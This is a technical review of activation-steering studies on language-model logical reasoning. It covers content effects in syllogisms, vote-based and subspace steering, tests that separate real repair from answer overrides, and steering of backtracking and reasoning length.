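|---|---|---|
| Valid | All apples are edible fruits. All edible fruits are fruits. So all apples are fruits. | All apples are vegetations. All vegetations are institutions. So some apples are institutions. |
| Invalid | All apples are edible fruits. All apples are fruits. So all edible fruits are fruits. | All apples are institutions. All vegetations are institutions. So all apples are vegetations. |

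The valid argument about institutions assumes, as classical logic does, that at least one apple exists. The plausible invalid argument has true premises and a true conclusion, but the same premises would also be true in a world where some edible fruits were not fruits. A model that relies only on plausibility gets the top left and bottom right cells correct and the other two incorrect.

Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, measured this tendency in Qwen2.5-32B, which had to answer without writing out its reasoning. The model correctly judged 100% of valid arguments with true conclusions, but 61% of those with false conclusions. It correctly judged 98% of invalid arguments with false conclusions, but 68% of those with true conclusions.

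They also found a likely cause in the hidden states. They computed a validity vector, the difference in mean hidden state between arguments that the model had called valid and invalid, and a truth vector, the same difference between single statements that it had called true and false. In Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen3-14B, the cosine between the two vectors was about 0.5 to 0.6. Vectors for unrelated judgements, such as whether a request is harmless, had cosines between −0.17 and 0.13 with the validity vector. Adding or subtracting the truth vector at certain late layers flipped most verdicts on validity, and doing the same with the validity vector flipped most verdicts on truth.

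This overlap can't be the whole explanation, because the content effect fell sharply when the models reasoned step by step, even though the two vectors remained about as similar.

Bertolazzi and colleagues then tried to separate the two judgements by adding the difference between the model's average state when judging validity and its average state when judging truth. On Qwen2.5-32B this cut the content effect by about four fifths, but accuracy only rose from 81.6% to 82.2%. The model made about as many mistakes as before, but they were spread more evenly over the four kinds of argument. On Qwen3-14B the paper reports that accuracy rose from 86.5% to 96.7%, but it also reports 96.7% for step-by-step reasoning without steering, so one of the two figures may be a copying error.

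### A vector from right and wrong verdicts

Valentino and colleagues had eight instruction-tuned Llama, Gemma and Qwen models of 1 to 9 billion parameters answer "valid" or "invalid" immediately. They trained linear probes at each layer to predict whether an argument was valid and whether it was plausible. Information about both peaked in the third quarter of the layers, so they steered there, at the last token of the prompt.

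Their steering vector is a difference in means, but they did not contrast valid with invalid arguments. They ran each model on 2,400 training arguments and sorted the hidden states by whether the model's verdict was correct:

v = (average state before correct verdicts) − (average state before incorrect verdicts)

If plausibility causes most of the incorrect verdicts, this vector should point away from plausibility's influence. The researchers tried strengths from −3 to 3 on 2,400 test arguments. The table shows the best strength for the Llama and Gemma models and the two smaller Qwen models.

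| Model | Best α | Accuracy | Content effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.9 | 58.2% → 73.6% | 44.0 → 6.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0 | 77.8%, no change | 17.5, no change |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.9 | 78.3% → 85.1% | 30.8 → 14.0 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 1.8 | 73.3% → 74.1% | 32.4 → 20.8 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.6 | 85.0% → 83.3% | 8.5 → 1.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 0.3 | 75.7% → 77.8% | 14.4 → 12.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0 | 85.3%, no change | 7.1, no change |

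Llama 3.2 1B gained the most from steering, while Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 2.5 3B did best without it. Putting four solved examples in the prompt generally did not remove the bias either, and often lowered accuracy.

"Best" here means the highest ratio of accuracy to content effect, which becomes very large when the content effect is close to zero. For Gemma 2 9B, the ratio rose from 10 to 43 even though the model became less accurate. *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026), which describes an entry in a competition on content effects, criticises the competition's ranking metric for a similar sensitivity on small samples.

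The content-effect score mixes two faults, judging arguments by their plausibility and favoring one verdict. It averages the gap in accuracy between plausible and implausible arguments with the gap between valid and invalid arguments of equal plausibility. On a balanced test, a model that calls every argument valid is right on half the plausible arguments and half the implausible ones, so the first gap is 0. The second is 100, which makes the score 50. A model that judges purely by plausibility also scores 50 if one ignores the sign of each gap. Bertolazzi and colleagues avoid the problem by comparing only arguments of the same validity, so that a constant verdict scores 0 and judging purely by plausibility scores 1.

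Before steering, Llama 3.2 1B had an accuracy of 58.2% and a content effect of 44.0, close to both of these hypothetical models. Steering clearly spread its mistakes more evenly, but it may have done so by weakening a tendency to give the same verdict, with plausibility playing little part.

The negative strength for this model supports the same conclusion. The vector points from the average incorrect verdict to the average correct one, yet subtracting it worked best. If a model calls nearly everything valid, its correct verdicts are mostly on valid arguments and its incorrect ones mostly on invalid arguments. The vector then separates valid from invalid arguments rather than good from bad reasoning, and subtracting it would make the model answer "invalid" more often. If a model calls nearly everything invalid, subtracting the vector would make it answer "valid" more often.

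### Letting similar examples vote

Valentino and colleagues investigated why Llama 3.2 3B had not responded, and found that a negative α generally raised accuracy on valid arguments, while a positive α generally raised it on invalid ones. No single α could therefore help with both, but a method that identified the type of argument could choose the sign accordingly.

They first adapted CAST, the conditional method described earlier, to choose the sign by comparing the hidden state with one average for valid arguments and one for invalid arguments. Averages lose detail, so they also built K-CAST, which keeps the individual examples. K-CAST stores the hidden state of every training argument with a label y, which is +1 for a valid argument and −1 for an invalid one. For a new argument, it finds the k stored states with the highest cosine similarity and lets them vote:

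ŷ = sign(y₁ + y₂ + … + y_k)

h′ = h − ŷαv

If four of the five nearest examples are valid, ŷ is +1 and the method subtracts αv, which helps with valid arguments. If most are invalid, it adds αv.

| Model | Method | Accuracy | Content effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | No steering | 77.8% | 17.5 |
| | CAST | 81.0% | 15.7 |
| | K-CAST | 92.6% | 4.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | No steering | 85.3% | 7.1 |
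| | CAST | 85.9% | 4.4 |
| | K-CAST | 85.3% | 5.2 |

The largest accuracy gain that Valentino and colleagues highlight is almost 15 points, on Llama, but much of it may come from the vote. K-CAST chooses the sign by predicting whether the argument is valid, which is the question the model is supposed to answer. If the vote were right 93% of the time and the push were strong enough to settle every verdict, the steered model would score 93% however poor its own judgement was.

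CAST and K-CAST use the same kind of steering vector but pick its sign differently, so K-CAST's 11.6-point lead over CAST on Llama comes mainly from a better guess at the answer. Valentino and colleagues do not report how often the vote was right or compare the steered model with a program that prints the vote.

In a follow-up that shares an author with this study, *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Maraia, Valentino and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to guess an argument's validity from the hidden states of Qwen-2.5-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B. The classifiers were right about 95% of the time on English syllogisms. The researchers also trained one steering network for valid arguments and another for invalid ones. When they used the true label to choose between the networks, accuracy reached about 100% on the widely used languages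 they tested. They conclude that the classifier's accuracy limits how well this kind of conditional steering can work.

The vote may also work by recognising familiar patterns. Valentino and colleagues drew their training and test arguments from the same set of syllogism patterns, and the pattern alone determines whether an argument is valid. A program by Fu, He and colleagues (2026) extracts the pattern from the text and looks it up in a table of the 24 classically valid forms. On the main English-style task of classifying syllogisms, this lookup needs no steering, and it scored a perfect 100 on the competition's first subtask.

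The main method of Maraia and colleagues does without an explicit vote. They rewrote each syllogism with letters, so that "All flowers need water" became "All X need Y", and recorded the model's hidden states for both versions. A small network learns to predict the state for the lettered version from the state for the original, and the method blends the prediction â into the hidden states:

h′ = (1 − α)h + αâ

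The strength α increases from zero at the start of the syllogism to its maximum at the last token of the prompt. If the method only removed the influence of content, a steered model should do about as well on ordinary syllogisms as on lettered ones. In English, all six models did better on the ordinary ones. Mistral-7B judged 85% of the lettered syllogisms correctly, but about 97% of the ordinary ones after steering.

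Something besides removing the content must be helping. Maraia and colleagues trained the network to imitate lettered syllogisms that the model had judged correctly and that shared the original's validity, and to stay away from those with the opposite validity. The network could therefore have learned to tell valid from invalid arguments itself and passed the result to the model through â.

### Beyond syllogisms

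If steering made the models rely on logical form, it should also help with other logic problems. Valentino and colleagues tested their syllogism vectors on two of them. In ProntoQA, a model must decide whether a statement follows from a chain of invented rules, such as "All flurps are red". Rulebreakers tests whether a model can detect when a formally correct inference conflicts with what people know about the world.

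| Model | ProntoQA | Rulebreakers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 49.6% → 53.6% | 40.2% → 38.6% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 62.2% → 52.2% | 92.0% → 85.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 53.6% → 56.4% | 88.2%, no change |

Guessing gives 50% on ProntoQA's true-or-false questions. Llama and Qwen started near that level and stayed near it, so their gains of 4.0 and 2.8 points are weak evidence of better deduction. Gemma started clearly above 50%, and steering removed most of that advantage. Gemma's drop on Rulebreakers is easier to explain, because the task rewards using the world knowledge that the vector is supposed to suppress.

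Valentino and colleagues had GPT-4.5 write new versions of the instruction, then applied steering vectors computed from the original wording. Steering remained effective, though the best strength changed.

### A subspace shared by words and symbols

Fang, Thai and Lei (2026), in *Discovering a Shared Logical Subspace*, steer models while they write out their reasoning. They start from the fact that one proof can take two forms. In words: Tweety is a bird, all birds can fly, therefore Tweety can fly. In symbols:

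bird(tweety)

∀x (bird(x) → can_fly(x))

can_fly(tweety)

The verbal and symbolic versions of a proof are worded differently, so whatever their hidden states have in common might be the logic. Fang and colleagues feed both versions of each proof to the model and average each version's hidden states over the tokens of the proof, which gives one verbal and one symbolic vector per problem at every layer.

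They then apply canonical correlation analysis (CCA), a statistical method from 1936 for finding what two sets of measurements share. CCA looks for a direction a in the verbal states x and a direction b in the symbolic states y, such that the two projections rise and fall together as closely as possible across the problems:

choose a and b to maximise corr(x · a, y · b)

An invented example with two coordinates shows how it works.

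| Problem | Verbal state | Symbolic state |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 5) | (3, 2) |
| 2 | (2, 2) | (6, 4) |
| 3 | (3, 1) | (4, 6) |
| 4 | (4, 2) | (2, 8) |
| 5 | (5, 5) | (5, 10) |

The first verbal coordinate and the second symbolic coordinate increase together, so CCA picks a = (1, 0) and b = (0, 1), with a correlation of 1. The other two coordinates, whose correlation with each other is 0, get zero weight. CCA then looks for more pairs of directions that are uncorrelated with the ones already found.

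Fang and colleagues first compress the states with PCA, keeping 98% of the variance, and then take 32 pairs from CCA. They make the 32 verbal directions perpendicular to one another and, with the projection formula given earlier, compute Ph, the part of a hidden state h that lies in the shared subspace. During generation they strengthen this part at one layer:

h′ = h + α‖h‖ · Ph / ‖Ph‖

If h = (3, 4) and the subspace is the first axis, then Ph = (3, 0). With α = 0.08, the push has length 0.08 × 5 = 0.4, so the new state is (3.4, 4). The state (−3, 4) would become (−3.4, 4). The formula amplifies whatever component the state already has in the subspace and, unlike K-CAST, doesn't require a guess about the right answer. Fang and colleagues chose the layer and strength on separate development problems. Steering slowed Llama-3.1-8B only from 179 to 176 tokens per second.

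The experiments used five models and four sets of problems. FOLIO has short stories, each with a hypothesis to judge, and PrOntoQA here requires five steps of deduction. ProofWriter gives facts and rules, and has one version that treats unstated facts as false (closed) and another that treats them as unknown (open). Each cell shows percent accuracy with plain step-by-step prompting, then with steering, and then, in brackets, with step-by-step prompting plus three worked examples and no steering.

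| Model | FOLIO | PrOntoQA | ProofWriter, closed | ProofWriter, open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 51.7 → 61.1 (60.6) | 70.6 → 75.4 (72.4) | 51.4 → 55.6 (66.4) | 50.7 → 55.3 (63.7) |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 51.2 → 53.7 (42.4) | 50.0 → 53.4 (61.4) | 46.6 → 49.8 (56.8) | 37.1 → 38.7 (51.5) |
| Llama-2-13B | 42.9 → 45.8 (51.2) | 48.6 → 55.0 (51.2) | 54.6 → 56.6 (58.0) | 39.1 → 42.9 (42.9) |
| Gemma-2-9B | 58.1 → 65.5 (68.0) | 87.4 → 90.2 (82.8) | 71.4 → 73.8 (72.8) | 75.0 → 76.6 (71.9) |
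| Phi-3-mini | 62.6 → 66.0 (68.0) | 59.6 → 70.6 (63.8) | 59.6 → 63.4 (69.2) | 51.1 → 56.1 (73.9) |

Steering beat plain step-by-step prompting in all 20 cases, by 1.6 to 11 points and 4.3 on average. The smallest gains are weak evidence individually, because the test sets contain only about 500 problems each (203 for FOLIO), and 1.6 points on 500 problems is eight more correct answers. But if steering had no effect, gains in all 20 cases would be very unlikely.

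Three worked examples did better than steering in 11 cases, worse in 8 and equally well in one. Their advantage was largest on ProofWriter, where they raised Phi-3-mini's accuracy from 51.1% to 73.9%, while steering raised it to 56.1%. In 14 of 20 cases, steering did better than a method that samples three answers and takes the most common one, and it used about a third of the computation. Adding steering to either method also improved accuracy on PrOntoQA with Llama-3.1-8B, from 72.4% to 74.6% with the three worked examples and from 79.0% to 81.0% with the three-sample method.

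### Is the shared subspace about logic?

Fang and colleagues compared steering in the shared subspace with steering along random directions, using Llama-3.1-8B on PrOntoQA. Random directions brought no consistent gain and often lowered accuracy. In the shared subspace, a moderate positive α raised accuracy and a negative one lowered it sharply. This rules out the possibility that any disturbance of that size would help, but random directions are a weak baseline. A subspace computed from verbal proofs alone would better test whether the symbolic version contributes anything.

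The size of the subspace also matters. The model scored 73.0% with 16 directions, 75.4% with 32, and 71.0% with 64, compared with 70.6% without steering. Fang and colleagues did not retune the layer or strength for the other sizes, which may explain some of the difference.

CCA picks up everything the two versions share, which includes the individuals and properties they name, such as Tweety and flying, as well as their logic. When Fang and colleagues measured which words had the largest share of their hidden state in the subspace, names and concepts ranked highest, and quantifiers and negations such as "all" and "not" ranked lower. FOLIO has no written proofs, so they paired each story with its translation into symbols and added the same sentence giving the correct answer to both versions. Part of that subspace could therefore represent the words "true" and "false". The test problems don't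 include the answer, so this doesn't leak it, but it makes the subspace harder to interpret as a record of reasoning.

Results on unfamiliar problems are more encouraging. Fang and colleagues took the subspace from PrOntoQA's invented rules and applied it to LogiQA 2.0, a set of questions from Chinese civil service examinations, adjusting only the steering strength. Llama-3.1-8B improved from 51.8% to 56.2% at judging whether a conclusion follows, and from 48.8% to 51.8% on multiple-choice questions. Phi-3-mini gained 3.6 and 2.6 points on the same two tasks. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, Llama's accuracy hardly changed (65.2% and 65.0%). The gains are small, but the LogiQA problems share neither the vocabulary nor the format of the original proofs.

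### What changed in the written reasoning

Fang and colleagues also compared the reasoning Llama-3.1-8B wrote out with and without steering on 500 PrOntoQA problems. Steering made the reasoning about 2 steps longer on problems the unsteered model had answered correctly, and almost 10 steps shorter on problems it had answered incorrectly.

The choice of words shifted as well. "Know" appeared 33% less often and "given" 13% less often, while "since" rose by 7% and "so" by 18%. "Because" fell by 18%. These are raw counts, so the shorter texts alone would lower some of them, but shorter texts can't explain the increases in "since" and "so".

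In one example, the unsteered model found the fact it needed about a character called Polly, then repeatedly said it could not conclude anything, and gave the wrong answer. The steered model reasoned that Polly is a shumpus and shumpuses are not snowy, so Polly is not snowy, and stopped there.

Breaking out of such loops could raise accuracy without improving any single deduction. Fang and colleagues limited each answer to 1,024 tokens and counted it as wrong if the model had not reached a verdict by then. They do not report how many unsteered answers hit this limit, so some of the 4.8-point gain on this benchmark may come from more answers finishing within it.

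## Is the reasoning repaired, or only the answer overridden?

If most of the questions a model gets wrong have the same correct answer, a steering vector can raise the model's score just by making it give that answer more often, without making it any better at judging arguments. Such an intervention is a label override. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (Yuan and Vlachos, 2026) introduces a test for label overrides and applies it to a vector that seemed to have completely repaired a logical failure.

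### Accepting every conclusion

The failure appears on a dataset of short inferences generated from relations in the Wikidata database. The model reads a premise and a conclusion, writes reasoning, and answers "entailment" (the conclusion follows) or "contradiction". The table shows the four kinds of question and the accuracy of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct.

| Premise | Conclusion | Expected answer | Accuracy |
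|---|---|---|---|
| Alice is a friend of Bob. | Bob is a friend of Alice. | entailment | 99.7% |
| Alice is taller than Bob. Bob is taller than Charlie. | Alice is taller than Charlie. | entailment | 100% |
| Alice is married to Bob. | Alice is married to Alice. | contradiction | 0% |
| Alice is next to Bob. Bob is next to Charlie. | Alice is next to Charlie. | contradiction | 0% |

The model answered "entailment" to nearly all of the 16,384 questions. It still scored 69.6%, because that is roughly the share whose correct answer is "entailment". Changing the labels to "Yes" and "No", or to "A" and "B", made no difference.

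The expected answer in the last row is questionable. Three people at a round table are all next to one another, so the conclusion neither follows from the premises nor contradicts them. Questions of this kind make up 42% of the supposed contradictions.

In a larger run with 18 models, 12 recognised fewer than 1% of contradictions. Five of those also recognised fewer than 10% of valid inferences, so they were probably giving no readable answer. The other seven, from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, recognised valid inferences far more often than contradictions. The base version of Llama-3.2-3B did the opposite, recognising 89% of contradictions and 5% of valid inferences. Part of the failure may therefore be a preference for one answer rather than a gap in logic.

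### How the answer gets into the vector

Yuan and Vlachos built the steering vector as Valentino and colleagues did for syllogisms, by subtracting the average state for incorrect answers from the average state for correct ones. For Llama, both groups consisted of 100 contradiction questions. The model had answered those in the correct group apparently with the help of solved examples in the prompt. The correct answer to a contradiction question is always "contradiction", and the incorrect answer is "entailment". The subtraction therefore compares states in which the model is about to write "contradiction" with states in which it is about to write "entailment", so correct reasoning can't be separated from writing "contradiction" in this data.

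They added the vector at layer 13 of 16, scaled to length 1 and multiplied by α = 1.5. A gate switched steering on only for the two kinds of question whose answer is "contradiction". With the gate, accuracy on these questions rose to 100% in Llama and in one model each from the Gemma, Qwen and DeepSeek families, and the other questions were unaffected. But a program that printed "contradiction" whenever the gate opened would have got the same result.

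### When steering amounts to a bonus

A vector added just before the unembedding shifts each logit by a fixed amount. Let U_c and U_e be the columns of the unembedding matrix for the first tokens of "contradiction" and "entailment", and let m be the first token's logit minus the second's, so that the model prefers "contradiction" if m is positive. Adding αv gives:

m(h + αv) = m(h) + αv · (U_c − U_e) = m(h) + β

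The term β doesn't contain h, so it is the same for every question. Steering therefore adds a constant bonus for one answer, however the researcher found v. Under the softmax formula, which *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) also uses to model steering, the bonus multiplies the odds of "contradiction" against "entailment" by e^β, or about 20 for a bonus of 3.

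The table applies two bonuses to four questions with invented preferences.

| Question | Correct answer | m without bonus | Bonus 2.5 | Bonus 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | entailment | −5 | −2.5 | +1 |
| 2 | entailment | −3 | −0.5 | +3 |
| 3 | contradiction | −2 | +0.5 | +4 |
| 4 | contradiction | −1 | +1.5 | +5 |

Without a bonus, the model answers "entailment" every time. With a bonus of 6, it answers "contradiction" every time. With a bonus of 2.5, it gets all four questions right, because it already leaned less towards "entailment" on the real contradictions and only its threshold was wrong. A constant bonus can therefore produce a perfect score, but it can't change how the model ranks the questions.

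The derivation is exact only at the end of the network. At layer 13 of 16, three more layers process the vector, and the model rescales the final state before the unembedding. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) trained single vectors with reinforcement learning to improve Qwen2.5-Math-7B at mathematics. The last-layer vector mainly made the model start its answer with "To". Appending "To" to the prompt raised accuracy by 10 to 11 points, about three quarters of the vector's gain. A vector just one layer earlier did better, and much of its effect passed through the last feed-forward block, so it did more than make certain tokens more likely.

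Yuan and Vlachos did not report the cosine between Llama's vector and U_c − U_e, though it is easy to measure. They leave this check to future work, so their evidence is the model's behaviour.

### Steering where the model is already right

Yuan and Vlachos's test, Cross-Rule Transfer, uses rules from the same domain that the model already handles with at least 95% accuracy. The researcher steers the model on all these questions, without a gate. If accuracy stays high, they classify the intervention as a repair. If accuracy collapses and most of the errors are the answer that steering favours, they classify it as an override. Tests on unrelated tasks such as trivia can miss an override because the favoured word is never a possible answer.

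On 500 valid inferences, unsteered Llama answered 99.6% correctly. With the vector, accuracy fell to 40.4%, and the number of false contradictions rose from 2 to 298. A vector from principal component analysis lowered accuracy to 44.2%. On a subset of MNLI, a collection of more natural sentence pairs, a vector built from failures on that dataset lowered accuracy to 35.4%.

Llama was the only model that gave a valid result. Qwen-3.5-9B was right on only 45.2% of these inferences before steering, far below the threshold. Its vector pushed the other way, towards "entailment", and raised accuracy to 74.2%.

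The most informative control varied which tokens received the vector. Steering only the final label token recovered 100% of the contradictions, while steering only the reasoning before it recovered none. The vector's effect on the reasoning therefore contributed nothing to the corrected answers.

Another control replaced the vector with a direct bonus of 3 on the logit of the favoured answer. On three other reasoning tasks, with 100 questions each, the bonus and the vector gave identical accuracies: 50%, 29% and 46% for Llama, and 56%, 60% and 22% for Qwen. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because Llama switched from always answering "entailment" to always answering "contradiction", and any two interventions that force the same constant answer must get the same score. Yuan and Vlachos had also chosen the size of the bonus to match the vector's effect on the logits.

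They also moved Llama's vector into Qwen-3.5-9B. Because the two models' hidden states have different lengths, they fitted a linear map between them on 1,000 pairs of states. The translated vector raised Qwen's accuracy on contradictions from 6.2% to 96.6%, while a random map changed nothing. The two models may well store "about to write *contradiction*" in similar ways, but they could also share a representation of contradiction itself, and the transfer can't show which.

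A vector computed after randomly shuffling the success and failure labels also turned every answer into "contradiction". When the states form two clusters, much of the noise left by shuffling lies along the line between them, and scaling the vector to a fixed length restores its strength. *SteerCheck* (2026) similarly reports that vectors from randomised labels kept much of the original direction. In theory, a shuffled vector should point towards "entailment" about half the time, but Yuan and Vlachos describe only one outcome.

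### Where the study disagrees with itself

The main text describes the vector as the average "entailment" state minus the average "contradiction" state, which would push towards "entailment". The construction in the appendix, the logit formula and the 298 false contradictions all imply the reverse, so the sign in the main text is probably a mistake.

The results for different strengths raise a more serious problem. According to the text, steering is too weak to help at α = 0.5 or below, overrides answers everywhere from 1.0 upwards, and at no strength restores the contradictions without destroying the valid inferences. The table of results for ungated steering contradicts this:

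| α | The original dataset | CLUTRR, a test of family relations |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69.6% | 50.0% |
| 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0 | 100% | 100% |
| 1.5 and 2.0 | 68.3% | 50.0% |

If these figures cover both kinds of question, as the 69.6% baseline suggests, then the weaker vectors corrected every wrong answer on contradictions and introduced no errors. The drop to 40.4% would come from too large an α. If the figures cover only contradictions, as a phrase in the appendix suggests, 100% could mean that the model always answered "contradiction", but then the baseline should be 0%.

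The 68.3% is also inconsistent with the 40.4%. Even if the model got every contradiction right, it would need to get at least 54% of the valid inferences right to score 68.3% overall.

A perfect score at a moderate strength would not prove a repair, because a well-chosen bonus can achieve one too. In *Logical Judgments Under Pressure* (2026), adding a fixed bonus of 2 to one answer's score flipped 75.0% of the targeted answers on one logic task and 78.3% on another, with no damage to the other class. Settling the question would require repeating Cross-Rule Transfer at α = 1.0 and comparing the vector with bonuses of several sizes.

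There are smaller discrepancies in which tokens received the vector (the final prediction tokens in one place, all generated tokens in another) and in Llama's accuracy on contradictions before steering (15% in one table, 0% elsewhere). The results for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen3-8B don't fit the explanation either. Its accuracy on CLUTRR rose from 0% to 100%, which Yuan and Vlachos attribute to the vector forcing a readable label that happened to be correct. But CLUTRR questions are split evenly between two answers, so forcing the same label every time would score only 50%.

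The evidence for an override is therefore good for Llama-3.2-1B at α = 1.5, where the label-token experiment and the constant answers both support it. The evidence is unclear at lower strengths and limited for other models.

### Independent evidence from relabelled answers

Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) reached a related result in *What Does Activation Steering Control?* They computed vectors on NormBank, a set of everyday situations in which a behaviour is taboo, normal or expected, with the answers labelled A, B and C in that order. They then reassigned the letters and steered with the same vectors. A vector that had encoded "expected" should now favour whichever letter stands for that answer, while one that had encoded the letter would still favour C.

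Averaged over Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B, steering pushed more strongly towards the old letter than towards the intended meaning under all five new assignments of letters to answers. Under one of them, the push was 3.07 towards the old letter and −0.97 towards the intended meaning, so steering moved the models away from the answer it was supposed to favour. A component of the steering vector lying in directions that affect the letters' logits made up only 15.4% of the vector's squared length but accounted for 96.3% of the effect.

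The letter effect was weak halfway through the network and strongest at three quarters of its depth. It almost vanished when the vector came from the end of the situation, before the model had seen the answer options. But the vector does not always override the answer. In a larger test that also changed the order of the options, Qwen followed the meaning more than the letter. On a dataset of actions labelled bad, ok or good, the models on average did the same under every new assignment.

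### Two reasoning methods under the same test

K-CAST, a method from Valentino and colleagues, may override the answer without repairing the reasoning. It uses a vote on whether the argument is valid to pick the sign of α, which sets the direction of the push. The push comes just before the model writes "valid" or "invalid", at about the depth where the letter effect was strongest. One sign of α helped with valid arguments and the other with invalid ones, as would happen if the push simply made one of the two words more likely. In that case, the vote would be choosing which word to favor.

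The obvious control is to keep the vote but replace the vector with a bonus on the logit of "valid" or "invalid". If Llama 3.2 3B still gained as much, the vector would have added nothing beyond the vote. Valentino and colleagues did not report this comparison.

Steering in the shared logical subspace of Fang and colleagues looks less likely to override only the answer. They steer the written reasoning without a gate, and only strengthen the component each hidden state already has in the subspace. A state that leans towards "false" would lean further that way, so this alone wouldn't turn a wrong verdict into a right one. The gains also carried over to exam questions with different answer labels.

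Qwen3-4B solved 87.2% of the PrOntoQA problems without steering and 93.2% at the best of six steering strengths. Steering could fix at most the 12.8% that the model had failed, and the net gain was 6 percentage points, so it broke at most 6.8% of the problems, fewer than a crude override of the answers would have broken.

Steering may still push the model towards an answer instead of repairing its reasoning. The proofs that define the subspace for PrOntoQA and ProofWriter end with a sentence such as "The query is True", and the model's output ends with a line that gives the truth value. Fang and colleagues don't make clear whether steering stops before that line. Even if it does, steering the reasoning alone could still push the model towards an answer. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) describes an experiment that pushes every token of the reasoning towards "yes" or "no" in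 order to flip correct answers.

Fang and colleagues found that steering hardly changed accuracy on the common-sense test HellaSwag, but this check can't detect an override because HellaSwag doesn't use the labels "true" and "false". Switching the steering off just before the final line would be a better check. Neither method appears to have been tested with Cross-Rule Transfer.

### What a claim of repair should show

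Most of these checks come from Yuan and Vlachos, and the one that changes the answer labels comes from Gao and colleagues.

| Check | Result that points to an override |
|---|---|
| Steer without a gate on related problems the model already solves, including those where the favoured answer is wrong | Accuracy collapses, and the errors are mostly one answer |
| Replace the vector with logit bonuses of several sizes | A bonus does as well as the vector |
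| Keep the vector but change which word or letter stands for each answer | The push follows the old word or letter |
| Steer only the reasoning, then only the answer token | Only the second works |
| Compute many vectors from shuffled labels | Some work as well as the real one |
| Count how often the model gives each answer | One answer takes over |

*Identifying and Transferring Reasoning-Critical Neurons* (2026) reports that steering corrected some wrong answers but spoiled some right ones, and then adds a predictor that allows steering only when the model is likely to fail. This is reasonable, but results without such a gate still matter because the gated score doesn't show how many right answers the vector spoils on its own.

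The cleanest check uses a task with no fixed answer for steering to favour. Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026), in *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, trained a 3-million-parameter model on number puzzles, each with a different arithmetic expression as its answer. They steered it with vectors built from correct and incorrect solutions, and with vectors optimised directly to make correct answers more likely. When they steered attention heads, no setting fixed more than 5 of 256 puzzles, and the settings that fixed 5 broke 3 or 4 others.

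## What other behaviours have been steered?

Steering has seldom turned wrong answers into right ones, but models also have behaviours that do not depend on which answer is correct, such as how long they reason, their tone, which language they write in and whether they say that someone may be testing them.

### Backtracking and doubt

Reasoning models write a long chain of thought before they answer, and they often stop partway to question it. In *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o label the parts of such chains by purpose. Five DeepSeek-R1-Distill models, which learned to reason from the outputs of the much larger DeepSeek-R1, wrote an average of 27.6 sentences per task, compared with 14.4 for five ordinary models. The distilled models also devoted a larger share of their text to expressing uncertainty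 and to backtracking, which means dropping the current approach and trying another.

For each behaviour, Venhoff and colleagues averaged the hidden states of the passages with that label, including the token just before each passage, and subtracted the average over all the chains. They tested the vectors on 50 new tasks, using distilled models with 1.5, 8 and 14 billion parameters. Adding a vector generally raised the share of text that showed the behaviour, and subtracting it lowered the share. GPT-4o labelled both the examples and the results and sometimes made mistakes. They did not measure whether steering changed the accuracy of the answers.

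Backtracking partly predates reasoning training. According to *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025), a backtracking vector from a base model made the reasoning model fine-tuned from it backtrack. Multiplying this vector by the unembedding matrix did not give high scores to words typical of backtracking, such as "Wait", so the vector did more than directly raise the scores of those words. Vectors from later layers did favour such words, but they steered less well.

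Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, found that much of this checking doesn't change the answer. In about 87% of the solutions they sampled from Olmo 3 32B, Qwen 3 32B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, the model proposed only one answer, but it proposed it 4.7 to 8.6 times on average, depending on the model.

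To find a direction for confidence, they had the model rate its confidence from 0 to 9 after each proposal, and took the difference in means between proposals with high and low ratings. Steering towards high confidence raised the ratings and also made the model less likely to continue with a word such as "Wait" or "But". They built a second direction from the difference between final proposals and earlier ones. It controlled the chance of "Wait" about equally well but had little effect on the ratings, and the two directions were almost perpendicular.

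Steering that began at a proposal in the middle of the chain shortened the rest of the answer by 1,323 tokens on average, and steering towards doubt lengthened it by 2,511, with little loss of accuracy. A user can't know in advance where the proposals will fall, so Cheng and colleagues also steered gently from the first token. This cut the length by 8 to 20% and average accuracy by 0.4 to 2.3 points. On the mathematics contest AIME 2026, Olmo's accuracy fell from 80.8% to 75.8%, which is six fewer correct answers in 120 attempts. Waiting for 5,000 tokens before steering recovered most of the average loss in accuracy, but shortened answers by only 3 to 10%.

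### Shorter reasoning through flow matching

Adding a single vector to a group of states can make their average match another group's, but it can't change how the states spread around that average. Suppose states from long-winded reasoning have the values 0 and 4 on some coordinate, and states from direct reasoning have 5 and 7. The averages are 2 and 6, so the steering vector adds 4. The steered states then have the values 4 and 8, neither of which occurs in direct reasoning.

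Li, Bergner and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Large Reasoning Models towards Concise Reasoning via Flow Matching*, train a small network to move each state differently. Their method, FlowSteer, takes a state x₀ from a long-winded step and a state x₁ from a direct one, and picks a random point on the line between them:

x_t = (1 − t)x₀ + t x₁, with t between 0 and 1

The network takes only x_t and t as input and learns to predict the displacement x₁ − x₀. During generation, the method starts from the model's current state and follows the network's predictions from t = 0 to t = 1. In the example, the method could learn to move 0 to 5 and 4 to 7.

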